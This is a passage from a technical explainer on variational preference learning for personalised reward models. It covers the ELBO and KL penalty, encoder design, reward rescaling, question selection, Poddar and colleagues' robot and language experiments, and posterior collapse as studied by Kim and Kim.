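|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 9 to 1 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 81 to 1 | 0.988 | 0.890 |
| 3 | 729 to 1 | 0.999 | 0.899 |

The last column is the average of the two groups' choice probabilities, weighted by the posterior. It cannot exceed 0.90, because readers in the concise group still choose the detailed answer one time in ten.

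Three answers are enough here because the two groups answer the question so differently. If the developer instead asked readers to choose between a correct answer and a wrong one, and both groups chose the correct one 95% of the time, the odds would stay at 1 to 1 no matter how many such questions the readers answered.

The calculation needs a list of the types, the share of people in each, and how each type chooses. VPL has no such list, and it has to learn how each type chooses from the same labels it uses to infer each person's type.

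### The evidence lower bound

A good reward model assigns high probability to the labels people gave, so the developer wants log p(D) to be high for each person, where D is that person's labels. To avoid the integral over z, VPL uses a lower bound on log p(D) that is easy to estimate.

Take any probability distribution q(z). Then

log p(D) = log ∫ p(D given z) p(z) dz

= log ∫ q(z) × [p(D given z) p(z) / q(z)] dz

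≥ ∫ q(z) × log [p(D given z) p(z) / q(z)] dz

= average over q of log p(D given z) − KL(q ‖ prior)

The second line multiplies and divides by q(z), which turns the integral into an average over values of z drawn from q without changing its value. The third line moves the logarithm inside that average. The logarithm curves downwards, so by Jensen's inequality the log of an average is at least as large as the average of the logs. For example, for the numbers 1 and 9, the log of the average is 1.61 and the average of the logs is 1.10. The last line separates the result into two terms.

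This is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. The average of log p(D given z), often called the reconstruction term, measures how well values of z drawn from q explain the person's choices. The KL term penalizes moving q away from the prior.

The derivation holds for any q, so even an encoder that has just started training and produces nonsense gives a valid lower bound, though a very low one. The bound falls short of log p(D) by exactly the KL divergence from q to the true posterior. A developer can therefore move q towards the posterior without calculating it, by holding the reward model fixed and adjusting the encoder to raise the bound.

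The two groups of readers show how the terms trade off. After one concise choice, log p(D) is log 0.5, or −0.693. Three possible encoders would give these bounds:

| Probability that q gives to the concise group | Fit | Penalty | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1.204 | 0 | −1.204 |
| 90% | −0.325 | 0.368 | −0.693 |
| 99% | −0.127 | 0.637 | −0.764 |

When the encoder assigns 90%, the answer from Bayes' rule, the bound equals log p(D). An encoder that assigned 99% after a single choice would fit that choice better, but the extra penalty would outweigh the gain.

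In practice, developers multiply the penalty by a factor β, called the KL weight. The objective is the ELBO when β is 1 and a looser lower bound on log p(D) when β is higher. When β is below 1, the objective can exceed log p(D), so it is no longer a lower bound. If β is 0, the best q in the example puts all of its probability on the concise group after one answer, because nothing penalizes overconfidence.

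The same β can also mean quite different amounts of caution in two papers, depending on how each counts labels. The derivation above adds up the log-probabilities of all of a person's labels and subtracts one penalty, as do Koo and colleagues. Poddar and colleagues write the bound for a single label and give the encoder a separate set of the person's labels. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, average the log-probabilities over the person's labels. In the single-label and averaged versions, the full penalty is weighed against one label's worth of fit. With β at 1, three concise choices would leave the best q at 90% instead of 99.9%, and a β of 1/3 would restore the Bayesian answer.

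### What the penalty costs

VPL's encoder outputs a Gaussian with a mean μ and a variance v in each dimension. With a standard Gaussian prior, the penalty has an exact formula:

KL = ½ × (μ² + v − 1 − ln v)

The total penalty is the sum over the dimensions. If the encoder outputs a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 for one dimension, the variance v is 0.25 and −ln v is 1.386, so the penalty for that dimension is ½ × (1 + 0.25 − 1 + 1.386), or 0.82. The unit is the nat, which measures information using natural logarithms, and 0.82 nats is about 1.2 bits. Moving the mean from 0 to 1 adds 0.50 nats, and narrowing the standard deviation from 1 to 0.5 adds 0.32.

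The penalty is zero only when the encoder returns the prior, which has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. If the encoder returned the prior for every user, z would carry no information about any of them. Kim and Kim found that VPL can fail in this way, with a reward model that doesn't use z.

Koo and colleagues cannot use this formula because their prior is a mixture of Gaussians, and the KL divergence from a Gaussian to such a mixture has no exact expression. They use the log-density of the mixture instead, and they cap the variance so that the encoder cannot match the prior just by widening its output distribution.

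### From text to a score

Kim and Kim say that VPL's pairing of an encoder with a reward model was inspired by the variational autoencoder. That network compresses its input, such as an image, into a latent vector and then reconstructs the input from the vector. VPL's reward model replaces the part that reconstructs the input, but it only has to reproduce people's choices.

**Embeddings.** A context set might contain eight comparisons, each with a prompt and two responses, which is a lot of text to run through a language model at every training step. Poddar and colleagues therefore run each prompt and response through a pre-trained language model once, before training, and save the result as an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the text. They use the embedding of the last token (the final word or piece of a word), which worked better than a weighted average over all the tokens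 or a specialised embedding method. The embeddings stay frozen during training, and the published code generates them in a separate step.

The **pair encoder**, a small two-layer network, combines the embeddings of the two responses in each context-set comparison into one vector. The input must include the label, because the same two responses are evidence for opposite tastes depending on which one the person chose. Koo and colleagues subtract the rejected response's embedding from the chosen one's and use only the difference, so that z reflects the direction of the preference more than the subject of the text.

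**Self-attention.** A context set can contain any number of comparisons, but the encoder must output one distribution. A self-attention layer computes weights based on how relevant the comparisons are to each other, then uses those weights to combine their vectors. In principle, this lets the encoder give more weight to a revealing choice than to one that almost everyone would make. The encoder outputs a mean and a spread for each dimension of z.

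**Sampling.** During training, the system draws a random z from that distribution instead of always using the mean. It does this by drawing a random number ε from a standard Gaussian for each dimension and calculating

z = μ + √v × ε

With a mean μ of 1, a standard deviation of 0.5 and an ε of −0.6, z is 0.7. When the draw is written this way, raising μ by 0.1 raises z by 0.1, so the optimiser can calculate how a change in the encoder's output would change the loss. It could not do this if z came directly from a random number generator.

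**Reward head.** The system joins z to the embedding of the new response and passes both through another small network, which outputs the reward. This network has to combine them nonlinearly. If it just added a score for the response to a score for z, the score for z would be the same for A and B and would cancel in r(A, z) − r(B, z), so the model would rank the responses identically for every user. Poddar and colleagues also fine-tune the language model with low-rank adaptation, which saves compute by training small additional matrices instead of all the model's weights.

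The vector z has 512 numbers in the version built on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, 1,024 in the one built on Llama-2-7B, and between 8 and 32 in the robot experiments. A user who answers eight questions can produce only 2⁸, or 256, different patterns of answers, so those answers contain at most 8 bits of information about the user. Most of the space in a 1,024-number z is therefore unused for any given set of questions, and the size of the vector doesn't show how much information the system has about someone.

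### Training on many samples of the same person

Poddar and colleagues found that the encoder did not learn well on larger datasets if each labelled pair came with only one context set. So they make four or eight copies of each pair and give each copy a different random set of comparisons from the same person. With the GPT-2 version, they draw 8 comparisons from a pool of 100. With the Llama version, the pool contains only 16, but that still allows 12,870 different sets of 8.

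This probably helps by discouraging memorisation. If a labelled pair always appeared with the same eight comparisons, the network could learn to associate that set with the label. When the set keeps changing and the label stays the same, the encoder does better by finding what the sets have in common, which is the person who made the comparisons.

Each training step then goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of labelled pairs, each with a context set from the same person.
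2. Run the context sets through the encoder to get a mean and a variance for z.
3. Draw z.
4. Attach z to both responses in the pair and calculate their rewards.
5. Calculate the usual Bradley–Terry loss from the two rewards.
6. Add β times the KL penalty.
7. Adjust the encoder and the reward model together to reduce the total.

Suppose the encoder outputs the one-dimensional Gaussian from before, with a penalty of 0.82, and the chosen response's reward is 1 higher than the rejected one's. The loss for the label is 0.31. With β at 1, the total loss is 1.13, mostly from the penalty.

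In their language experiments, though, Poddar and colleagues set β far lower. They used 0.0001 for Pets, a test set in which simulated users rank four animals, so a penalty of 0.82 would add less than 0.0001 to the loss. For UF-P, where simulated users judge chatbot answers by different qualities, they set β to 0, which removes the penalty. The encoder still outputs a mean and a spread, and the system still draws z at random, but the objective is no longer an evidence lower bound. With β at 0, VPL is closer to an ordinary learned summary of each user than its derivation suggests, and there is no particular reason for the encoder's spread to match how uncertain it should be. In the robot experiments, β repeatedly moved between 0 and 1 during training, so the penalty did affect the loss.

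### One policy for every user

A personalised reward model can score responses for a particular user, but it does not produce any. One option would be to train a separate policy for each person. VPL instead trains a single policy that takes z as an extra input, written π(action given s, z), and aims for the highest average reward over the whole prior:

maximise: average over z from p(z), and over the policy's behaviour, of the total reward r(s, z)

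For the robots, Poddar and colleagues start with recordings of movements that have no rewards. For each recording, they draw a z from the prior, score every state in the recording with r(s, z), and store z with the scores. Then they train the policy with implicit Q-learning, an algorithm that learns from recorded data without further trial and error. The policy receives many values of z during training and learns to behave differently depending on the value.

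After a new user answers the survey, the system draws a z from the encoder's distribution and gives it to the policy, which needs no further training. If the user later answers more questions, the system can run the encoder again on all of the answers.

Training the policy this way only works if the encoder's outputs for real users fall in the region that the prior covers. The KL penalty encourages this. Without it, the encoder could place a group of users at 6 on a dimension where the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A random draw from the prior exceeds 6 about once in a billion times, so the policy would get almost no training on serving that group. A developer who sets β to 0 for the reward model, as Poddar and colleagues did for UF-P, would need another way to choose z when training a policy. Poddar and colleagues did not face this problem in their language experiments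 because they trained only reward models. Koo and colleagues train a language model policy with DPO and take z from the distributions that the encoder inferred for actual users.

Users who have revealed little are harder to serve. Suppose a reader's answers fit the concise group and the detailed group equally well. The true posterior might have two peaks, but VPL's encoder can only output a single bell curve, which has to be broad enough to cover both. Drawing z at random from this curve could give the reader concise responses in one session and detailed ones in the next. Using the centre of the curve would be more consistent, but the centre might lie between the groups and correspond to a compromise that neither group wants. It is usually better to ask the reader another question.

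### Rewards on different scales

Another problem for a shared policy is that the reward model can add any constant to all the rewards for one value of z, and a different constant for another, without fitting the labels any worse. If a user prefers A to B, for example, rewards of 100 and 50 fit the label as well as rewards of 50 and 0.

This example is about where the scale starts, not how large its units are. In principle, the labels do determine the units, since a user who picks A 73% of the time has a reward gap of 1. But a very consistent user's labels determine the units poorly. If a user always picks A, a gap of 5 gives a loss of 0.007 per label and a gap of 50 gives a loss of practically zero. These losses are so close that the size of the gap depends on details such as how long training lasts. Poddar and colleagues found that different values of z did produce rewards on vastly different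 scales.

This makes it harder to train one policy for everybody. Suppose that success is worth 1 to users of one type and 50 to users of another, only because of how training happened to set the scales. Raising the second type's success rate by one percentage point adds 0.5 to their average reward, while raising the first type's by 40 points adds only 0.4. An optimiser that must trade them off will concentrate on the second type, although neither group cares more about success. For a language model, making a user's reward gaps five times larger has the same effect as dividing τ, the weight on the penalty for drifting from the starting model, by five.

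Poddar and colleagues also warn that a developer can't find out where users disagree by comparing unscaled rewards. If a response has a reward of 60 for one type of user and 10 for another, the developer can't tell from those two numbers which type likes it more.

Their repair replaces the reward with a probability of winning. They draw a fixed comparison set of states from the data, 1,000 of them in the robot experiments, and score each state by how often a user of type z would prefer it to a member of that set:

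new reward(s, z) = average over s′ in the comparison set of σ(r(s, z) − r(s′, z))

The result is always between 0 and 1. Any constant added to all of one user's rewards cancels out. Differences in scale still affect the result, but much less. For example, if the comparison set has three states with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, their new rewards are 0.30, 0.50 and 0.70. Multiplying the original rewards by 50 changes the new ones to 0.17, 0.50 and 0.83. The gap between the highest and lowest new rewards grows from 0.41 to 0.67, while the gap between the original rewards grows from 2 to 100.

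Poddar and colleagues call this version VPL-SPO because it resembles Self-Play Preference Optimization, an earlier method that also trains a policy on its probability of winning. The earlier method compares the policy's behaviour with fresh samples from the same policy, whereas VPL-SPO compares it with a fixed set of samples from existing data.

The average probability of winning is also the Borda count, which ranks responses badly when a developer calculates it across people who disagree. VPL-SPO avoids this problem by calculating it separately for each value of z. For any one user, a state with a higher r(s, z) is more likely to beat each member of the comparison set, so the new reward ranks states in the same order as the old one.

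Rescaling does change the distances between scores, and these distances depend on which states are in the comparison set. If the set mostly contains terrible states, all the decent ones will score near 1, and the policy will get little extra reward for choosing the best. Only the order matters when a robot makes a single choice, and Poddar and colleagues do not rescale the rewards in those tasks. In a longer task, rewards add up over many steps, so changing the distances can change which route has the highest total.

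VPL-SPO also removes any information about how strongly people feel. A user who cares a lot and one who barely cares can both have scores that run from nearly 0 to nearly 1. This is reasonable, and perhaps fairer, for a policy that serves each user separately, but it would be less suitable for a developer who wanted to add up rewards across users and choose one response for all of them.

Poddar and colleagues tried two simpler methods in a maze task, and both did worse. One divides each user's rewards by that user's average reward. Because the zero point of the reward scale is arbitrary, that average could be close to zero or negative. Dividing by a number close to zero would make the rewards very large, and dividing by a negative one would reverse their order. The other method divides all rewards by the largest reward for any z, which keeps the numbers small but doesn't remove the differences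 between users.

### Choosing which questions to ask

New users will probably not answer many questions before they get bored, so it matters which ones the system asks. VPL chooses questions by their information gain, also called mutual information, which is the amount that the answers are expected to reduce uncertainty about z. For one question it is

information gain = uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty about the answer if z were known

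Entropy measures the uncertainty in bits. A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice with probabilities of 90% and 10% has an entropy of 0.47. With the two equal groups of readers, three kinds of question give these results:

| How people answer | Uncertainty about the answer | Uncertainty if the group were known | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups pick A 90% of the time | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |
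| Everyone picks A 50% of the time | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| One group picks A 90% of the time, the other 10% | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

A useful question is one that different types of people answer differently and each type answers consistently. Choosing the questions whose answers are hardest to predict would not be enough, because when everyone is indifferent, the answer is as unpredictable as possible but reveals nothing about the person.

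How much a question reveals also depends on what else the system asks. After a reader chooses the concise response once, a second question about length adds only 0.21 bits on average, because the reader's group is already fairly clear. If people also differed in an unrelated taste, such as a liking for formal language, and were just as consistent about it, a question about that would add the full 0.53 bits. Poddar and colleagues measure the information gain of the whole set of questions, so a set of questions about the same thing scores lower.

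A pool of 100 comparisons contains about 186 billion different sets of eight, too many to try them all. Poddar and colleagues therefore sample a limited number of sets and keep the one whose answers they estimate would reveal the most about z. To make this estimate for each set, they run the encoder on every possible pattern of answers (4 patterns for two questions, 256 for eight) and use the resulting Gaussians.

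To simplify the calculation, they assume that every pattern of answers is equally likely. This is not quite true even in the example, where a reader answering two questions about length gives two concise answers 41% of the time, two detailed answers 41%, and each of the two mixed patterns 9%. The assumption assigns 25% to each pattern, so it gives too much weight to readers who contradict themselves.

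The scores also depend on how well calibrated the encoder's uncertainty is. If the encoder outputs a narrow distribution whatever the answers are, or barely changes its output when the answers change, the estimated information gain will be misleading. Poddar and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots, where it needed about half as many questions as random selection, and they suggest it might transfer to language models.

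The developer does this search once, after training, and every new user answers the same short list, usually two to four questions. Adding a new user therefore takes little work, but the system does not use the first answer to choose the second question. The questions also have to come from pairs already in the dataset. Poddar and colleagues would like to drop the survey eventually and infer z from preferences that people express during ordinary conversation.

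## What the original VPL experiments showed

Poddar and colleagues tested VPL on four robot tasks and two language datasets, using only simulated users. Each simulated user was a scoring rule that the researchers wrote, such as one that favored positions closer to a red goal. Because the researchers knew each user's preferences exactly, they could count how often the robot or the reward model got them right. But the experiments can't show whether real people choose in ways that VPL could learn from.

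The first experiment was a toy problem in which four simulated annotators judged points on a line. Each annotator's reward was a bell curve with a different centre. An ordinary Bradley–Terry (BT) reward model averaged the four curves into one. Distributional preference learning (DPL) gave wide distributions of scores, which correctly indicated disagreement but did not reveal the four peaks. VPL recovered a separate curve for each annotator.

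### Robots that have to infer the goal

Poddar and colleagues compared VPL's policies with policies trained on rewards from BT and from both versions of DPL. They also trained an "oracle" policy with access to the users' true rewards, as a guide to the best performance they could expect. They repeated the training five times from different random starting points.

In the maze task, a robot the size of a point starts at a random place and must travel to the goal in the user's favourite colour. It has to infer the colour from a few of the user's comparisons. When a user compares two positions, they choose the one with the shorter path to their favourite goal.

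If two users had goals at opposite ends of a straight ten-metre corridor, they would disagree about every pair of positions in it. Between the 2-metre and 7-metre marks, for example, each would choose the one closer to their own goal. A single reward fitted to their labels would therefore be flat along the whole corridor and wouldn't guide the robot toward either goal.

In the maze with two goals, the Bradley-Terry (BT) reward model averaged the two users' preferences, and the policy trained on it settled on a wrong goal. VPL reconstructed both users' rewards, and its policy did about as well as the oracle. With ten goals, BT failed to learn the task, while VPL reached individual users' goals more often than BT.

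The second task used a simulated robot arm that had to pick up a box and put it in one of two places on a table. The recorded movements used for training came from a planning program that chose between the two places at random. Policies trained with BT and DPL also chose at random, which would satisfy a user about half the time. VPL placed the box where the user wanted it. During successful runs, its predicted rewards closely matched the true rewards for both kinds of user, while DPL's had high variance.

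Poddar and colleagues chart the success rates without listing the numbers, and for VPL they report the best results from a search over settings such as the size of z. This makes it harder to judge how large VPL's lead is. The order of the methods is still believable, because BT and DPL receive no information about the current user, and no method can do these tasks well without it.

### Household tasks, with five users and with 100

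The other two robot tasks took place in Habitat, a simulator of home interiors. The robot already had routines for moving around and handling objects, so it only had to decide where to put something.

In the first experiment, the robot had to put a bowl in one of five places, such as the desk, the sofa or the coffee table. Each of five users had a random ranking of the places, and most happened to rank the desk first. The BT reward model learned the majority's preference and did not capture the other users' preferences. VPL reconstructed all five users' rewards, and the robot mostly identified the right place.

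Poddar and colleagues then increased the number of users to 100. There are 120 ways to rank five places, so the encoder faced a much more varied population, and VPL again did significantly better than the baselines. This shows that the encoder can cope with many different rankings. But the robot chooses the place with the highest predicted reward, so the test requires at most five different behaviours, even with 100 users.

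In the tidying task, users sorted five kitchen objects either by material (metal or plastic) or by function (tableware or cooking ware). The baselines correctly placed the objects that both kinds of user would put in the same place, but applied only one rule to the rest. VPL adapted to each user, and its accuracy rose with the number of questions each user answered.

More questions helped because some questions don't reveal which rule the user follows. If only two of the five objects go in different places under the two rules, a robot that asks about two objects at random will miss both of the useful ones 30% of the time. That figure falls to 10% with three questions and to zero with four. Poddar and colleagues write that VPL aligns with the users "perfectly" in this task, but this result depends on asking enough questions.

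### Reward scaling and better questions

VPL-SPO, the version with rescaled rewards, had the highest success rate in the maze. The variant that divided each user's rewards by their average failed badly, while the other variants performed decently. VPL-SPO also beat unscaled VPL in the maze with ten goals.

Scaling mattered less for the robot arm, where dividing by the largest reward worked about as well as VPL-SPO. Poddar and colleagues point out that the recordings for this task contained no bad attempts. Every recording showed the box going to a place that one of the two kinds of user wanted, so there were fewer mistakes that a badly scaled reward could reinforce.

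Choosing informative questions also led to better performance than asking random ones, at every number of questions that Poddar and colleagues tried. They report in the main text that this halved the number of questions needed, but in the appendix they describe about two chosen questions as comparable to about eight random ones, which would be a reduction of three quarters. Both figures come from simulated users, who don't get tired or answer carelessly.

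### How Poddar and colleagues built Pets and UF-P

For the language experiments, Poddar and colleagues needed comparisons from users with conflicting preferences. Realistic datasets of this kind did not exist at scale, so they made two synthetic ones.

For the Pets dataset, GPT-4 wrote 100 sentences each about birds, cats, dogs and rabbits. Both groups of simulated users like birds most and rabbits least, but one group prefers dogs to cats and the other prefers cats to dogs, so they agree on five of the six possible pairs of animals. The prompt always asks for a remark about one kind of pet, and the reward model has to predict which of two sentences the user would choose. A user might choose "Birds exhibit complex social behaviors within flocks" over a sentence about how cats communicate.

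The context set contains one to four other choices by the same user, each between a cat sentence and a dog sentence. Since the users never make mistakes, one choice is enough to identify the user's group. Poddar and colleagues call Pets a didactic test, and it is about as easy as a test of personalisation can be. They scored the models on all the pairs and, separately, on a "divergent" version containing only pairs of a cat sentence and a dog sentence.

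UF-P is based on UltraFeedback, a public dataset with 64,000 pairs of responses and separate ratings for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and how well each response follows instructions. Each simulated user judges responses by only one of these qualities and always prefers the response with the higher rating. UF-P-2 has two users, one who judges by helpfulness and one who judges by honesty, while UF-P-4 has a user for each of the four qualities.

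For UF-P-2, Poddar and colleagues removed every pair on which the two users agreed or either was undecided. About 4,000 pairs remained, or 6% of the original dataset. For UF-P-4, they removed the pairs on which all four users agreed, then each user's ties, which left about 7,500 pairs per user. They did this so that a model could succeed only by fitting the users' conflicting preferences and the context questions would be informative.

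The context questions came from a small fixed pool, which had 16 comparisons for Llama-2-7B. In UF-P-4, the encoder received a user's answers to two to eight of these questions, some of which might not distinguish between two of the users.

A fixed pool of questions makes the encoder's task much easier. In UF-P-2, the two users give opposite answers to every question, so an encoder that memorised the answers to 16 questions could identify the user from any one of them. It would not need to recognise honesty or helpfulness in unfamiliar text. The trained encoder may have learned something more general, but the test would give a similar score either way. The score is therefore weak evidence of how well VPL could infer someone's preferences from choices about new material, such as those in ordinary conversation.

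### Reward accuracy on the two datasets

Poddar and colleagues measured how often each reward model gave the higher score to the response that the simulated user preferred. The GPT-2 results are averages over three training runs, and the Llama results come from one. All figures are percentages:

| Test | Language model | BT | DPL | VPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, cats against dogs | GPT-2 | 63.3 | 70.6 | 100 |
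| Pets, all pairs | GPT-2 | 94.9 | 95.0 | 100 |
| UF-P-2 | GPT-2 | 49.8 | 49.6 | 74.8 |
| UF-P-4 | GPT-2 | 53.5 | 52.9 | 61.5 |
| UF-P-2 | Llama-2-7B | 47.2 | 49.5 | 76.4 |

VPL was the most accurate method in every test. Its lead over the better baseline ranged from 5 percentage points on all Pets pairs to 29 on cats against dogs, though Poddar and colleagues give the improvement as 10–25% in their introduction. On UF-P-2, VPL scored 1.6 points higher with Llama than with GPT-2, but this is no evidence that a larger language model helps, because there was only one Llama run and the standard deviation across the three GPT-2 runs was 2.0 points.

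A model can reach the baselines' 95% on Pets without personalising anything. Poddar and colleagues say that the datasets are imbalanced, so a model can beat random guessing by fitting the larger group. If this group provided 70% of the labels, a model that always predicted its preferences would be right on all five pairs that everyone agrees about and 70% of the time on the sixth, or 95% overall. DPL's scores on both versions of Pets are close to this.

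On UF-P-2, filtering the data practically guaranteed that BT would fail. The two users disagree about every remaining pair, so a single reward can match only one of them on each pair. With equal numbers of labels from both users, it would score 50%, the same as random guessing, however well it judged helpfulness. BT's 49.8% therefore follows from how the test was built. VPL's 74.8% is the informative result, because VPL could only beat 50% by using the context set.

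The 25-point gap also applies only to contested pairs. If a chatbot's users disagreed about 6% of pairs, as in UltraFeedback before the filtering, and VPL did no better than BT on the rest, VPL would raise overall accuracy by only about 1.5 points. That gain could still matter a great deal if the contested pairs contained the answers people cared about most.

UF-P-4 is a somewhat fairer test of BT. Where three users prefer one response and the fourth prefers the other, a single reward can be right 75% of the time, well above chance. BT reached only 53.5%. It may have predicted the ratings poorly in general, in which case part of VPL's 8-point lead reflects a weak baseline rather than the value of personalisation.

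VPL has to do two things to get a pair right. It must work out who the user is, and it must then judge which response that user would prefer. If it identified the user every time in UF-P-2, then its judgement was right 74.8% of the time. If its judgement was right 80% of the time, it must have identified the user about 91% of the time, because

0.91 × 0.80 + 0.09 × 0.20 = 0.75

In the second sum, if the model mistakes one user for the other, its prediction is correct only if it also misjudges the responses. Poddar and colleagues plotted the encoder's outputs for the two users and found two separate clusters, which suggests that most of the remaining errors were in judging the responses.

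Real users are unlikely to resemble these closely. Someone might put honesty first for medical questions, helpfulness first for recipes, and a mixture of the two everywhere else. VPL's z is continuous and could in principle represent such mixtures, but UF-P only required it to distinguish two or four fixed types. All the test users had also appeared in training, so "adapting to a new user" here meant recognising a familiar one from a few answers.

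The language experiments also trained only a reward model, so they couldn't show whether a chatbot trained on VPL's scores would give more honest answers to one user and more helpful answers to another. The robot experiments are stronger in this respect because they measured the trained policy's behavior.

### Flipped answers and a single user

People sometimes give answers that don't reflect what they usually want. After training, Poddar and colleagues simulated this by flipping some of the answers in the context set. VPL remained more accurate than the baselines with 25% of the answers flipped, and longer context sets made it more robust.

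More answers make it easier to identify a user's type when some answers are wrong. Suppose there are two types of user, every correct answer identifies the type, and a system picks the type that most answers indicate, guessing when they are tied. If a quarter of the answers are flipped at random, the system identifies the user's type 75% of the time from two answers, 84% from four and 93% from eight.

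The experiment left the training labels clean, so it doesn't show whether VPL could learn user types from inconsistent people. Random flips are also easier to average out than real mistakes, because someone who misunderstands a survey may give the same misleading answer to several questions.

With half of the answers flipped, the context set contained no information about the user, and VPL did only as well as BT. Any model that doesn't know the user scores about 50% on data like UF-P-2, so this result is weak evidence for Poddar and colleagues' view that VPL loses nothing when it has no useful information about someone. A better test would include pairs on which users agree, where BT does well and a personalised model given uninformative answers might not.

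A second test used only the UF-P-4 user who cares about honesty. With one user there is nothing to personalise, so VPL should at best match BT. BT scored 77.04% and VPL 77.16%, so the encoder and the random draws of z did not measurably lower VPL's score.

The single-user result also helps explain VPL's 61.5% score with all four users. When there was no doubt about who the user was, the model predicted the honesty ratings correctly about 77% of the time. If the other three ratings are about as easy to predict, most of the 16-point difference comes from uncertainty about the user. That would make sense, since honesty and truthfulness are closely related and the users who follow them probably give the same answer to many questions.

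### What is left of the method when β is zero

Poddar and colleagues list the KL weight β as 0 for UF-P in both their August 2024 preprint and the final NeurIPS version. The best-known VPL results on language, including the 74.8% and the 61.5%, therefore come from models trained without the KL penalty.

The training loss is then just the Bradley–Terry loss, averaged over random draws of z:

loss = average over z of −log σ(r(chosen, z) − r(rejected, z))

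Without the penalty, the only variational parts left are the encoder's Gaussian output and the random draw of z, and the draws mostly raise the loss. A reward gap of 2 in favour of the chosen response gives a loss of 0.127. If noise in z makes the gap 1 on half of the draws and 3 on the other half, the average gap is still 2, but the average loss is 0.181. Training can reduce this added loss by shrinking the spread of each Gaussian, or by moving the users' centres so far apart that the noise no longer matters. In either case, the encoder behaves more and more like one that assigns each context set a fixed vector.

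The gains on UF-P are therefore evidence for giving the reward model information about the user, but not that variational inference is the best way to produce that information. A comparison with an encoder that outputs a single vector, with no random draws, would help separate the benefit of variational inference from the benefit of having user information at all. The code Poddar and colleagues published for the language experiments includes BT and the two versions of DPL as baselines, but no such encoder.

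The missing penalty also limits what the language experiments can show about uncertainty. Poddar and colleagues suggest that a future system could refuse to answer when a user's preferences remain too uncertain. This requires the encoder's spread to reflect that uncertainty accurately, which the language experiments did not test.

The robot experiments are better evidence for the variational parts of VPL, because they used the KL penalty, the prior and the encoder's spread. Later replications on language data got lower scores from VPL, and Kim and Kim found that it can stop using z.

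## When the model ignores the user: posterior collapse and swap-guided learning

VPL's encoder can avoid the KL penalty entirely by outputting the prior for every user, a failure called posterior collapse. The reward model then learns to predict preferences without z, and VPL becomes an ordinary reward model with one reward function for all users. Kim and Kim found that VPL collapses on UF-P, the harder of its two language tests, and designed swap-guided preference learning (SPL) to prevent this.

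### What it costs to tell two groups apart

Suppose again that half of readers pick the concise answer 90% of the time and the other half pick it 10% of the time. A reader's context set clearly shows which group they belong to, and the encoder represents this with a single number drawn from a bell curve. The curve has a mean of 1 for one group and −1 for the other, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for both. The curves barely overlap, since a draw lands on the wrong side of zero only 2% of the time. The Gaussian penalty formula gives 0.82 nats for this output.

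Without z, the reward model can only give each answer a probability of 50%, so each choice it has to predict adds a loss of 0.693. If it knows the group, the average loss is

0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.325

Knowing the group therefore saves 0.368 nats per comparison. With β at 1, the balance depends on how many of the reader's comparisons the model has to predict:

| Comparisons to predict | Saving | Cost | Balance |
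|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.82 | −0.45 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.82 | −0.08 |
| 3 | 1.10 | 0.82 | +0.29 |

The few draws that land on the wrong side reduce the saving to about 0.33 per comparison, but three comparisons still repay the cost.

When there is only one comparison to predict, the best model makes the same prediction for every reader. A less informative z would have a smaller KL penalty but would still not help. With readers this consistent, each nat of information about the group reduces the prediction loss on a single choice by at most 0.64 nats, but adds at least one nat to the penalty.

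The one-comparison case applies to VPL because the published objectives weigh the whole penalty against the fit to a single label. This z therefore improves the objective only when β is below about 0.4. If the two groups disagreed about only half of the pairs, the threshold would be about 0.2.

Collapse can also begin without much of a penalty. Early in training, z is close to random, so relying on it makes the reward model's predictions noisier. The quickest way to lower the loss is to give z less weight. But the encoder learns about preferences only through the effect of z on predicted rewards, so if z has little weight, the encoder learns little and z stays close to random.

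### VPL's collapse on UF-P

Kim and Kim trained VPL with the language models Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. When they plotted z for the UF-P users, the different types of user formed a single cluster. Replacing z with random noise from the prior hardly changed the probability that the reward model gave to users' choices. The encoder's outputs carried some signal at the start of training, but they soon drifted to the prior's mean of 0 and variance of 1.

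Collapse was measured by counting active units, the dimensions of z that vary enough between users. The encoder gives each user in the evaluation set a mean for each of the 1,024 dimensions, and a dimension is active if the variance of its means across users is above 0.005. If no dimensions are active, the encoder gives practically the same output for everybody.

These are VPL's results at three values of β, averaged over three training runs:

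| Language model | β | UF-P-2 accuracy | UF-P-2 active units | UF-P-4 accuracy | UF-P-4 active units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 0.0000003 | 62.0% | 0% | 56.9% | 0% |
| 3B | 0.000003 | 62.4% | 88% | 57.0% | 0% |
| 3B | 0.00003 | 62.3% | 14% | 57.0% | 0% |
| 8B | 0.0000003 | 62.5% | 0% | 57.3% | 0% |
| 8B | 0.000003 | 62.7% | 91% | 57.1% | 0% |
| 8B | 0.00003 | 62.5% | 91% | 57.2% | 0% |

On UF-P-4, VPL collapsed at every β with both language models. It was about as accurate as an ordinary Bradley–Terry (BT) reward model, which scored 57.1% with the 3B language model and 57.4% with the 8B.

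The penalty can't fully explain the collapse. At the smallest β, a z that separates two groups adds 0.00000025 to the loss, while it could reduce the loss by 0.37 on each comparison the groups disagree about. Even if all 1,024 dimensions used 0.82 nats each, the penalty would total only 0.00025. On UF-P-2, multiplying the smallest β by ten raised the share of active units from zero to about 90%. If the penalty were causing the collapse, a higher β should have made it worse.

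A tiny penalty could still complete a collapse that began for another reason. Once the reward model stops using z, nothing opposes the penalty's pull towards the prior. AdamW, the optimiser in these experiments, divides each update by the size of recent gradients, so even a weak pull can then move the encoder a long way. This might explain why the encoder's outputs drifted all the way to the prior.

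Kim and Kim suggest two causes. First, people's feedback is noisy and ambiguous, and complicated text is difficult to compress into z, so the encoder's output is unstable during training and the reward head learns not to rely on it. Second, the reward head already receives the full prompt and response, which may be enough to predict the labels well without z.

The reward head can predict a choice from the text alone when all users agree about a pair of responses, but when they disagree, it needs z to tell which user is choosing. A capable reward head can therefore explain why z contributes less, but not why the model doesn't use z where it would still help. Unstable training could explain why it doesn't.

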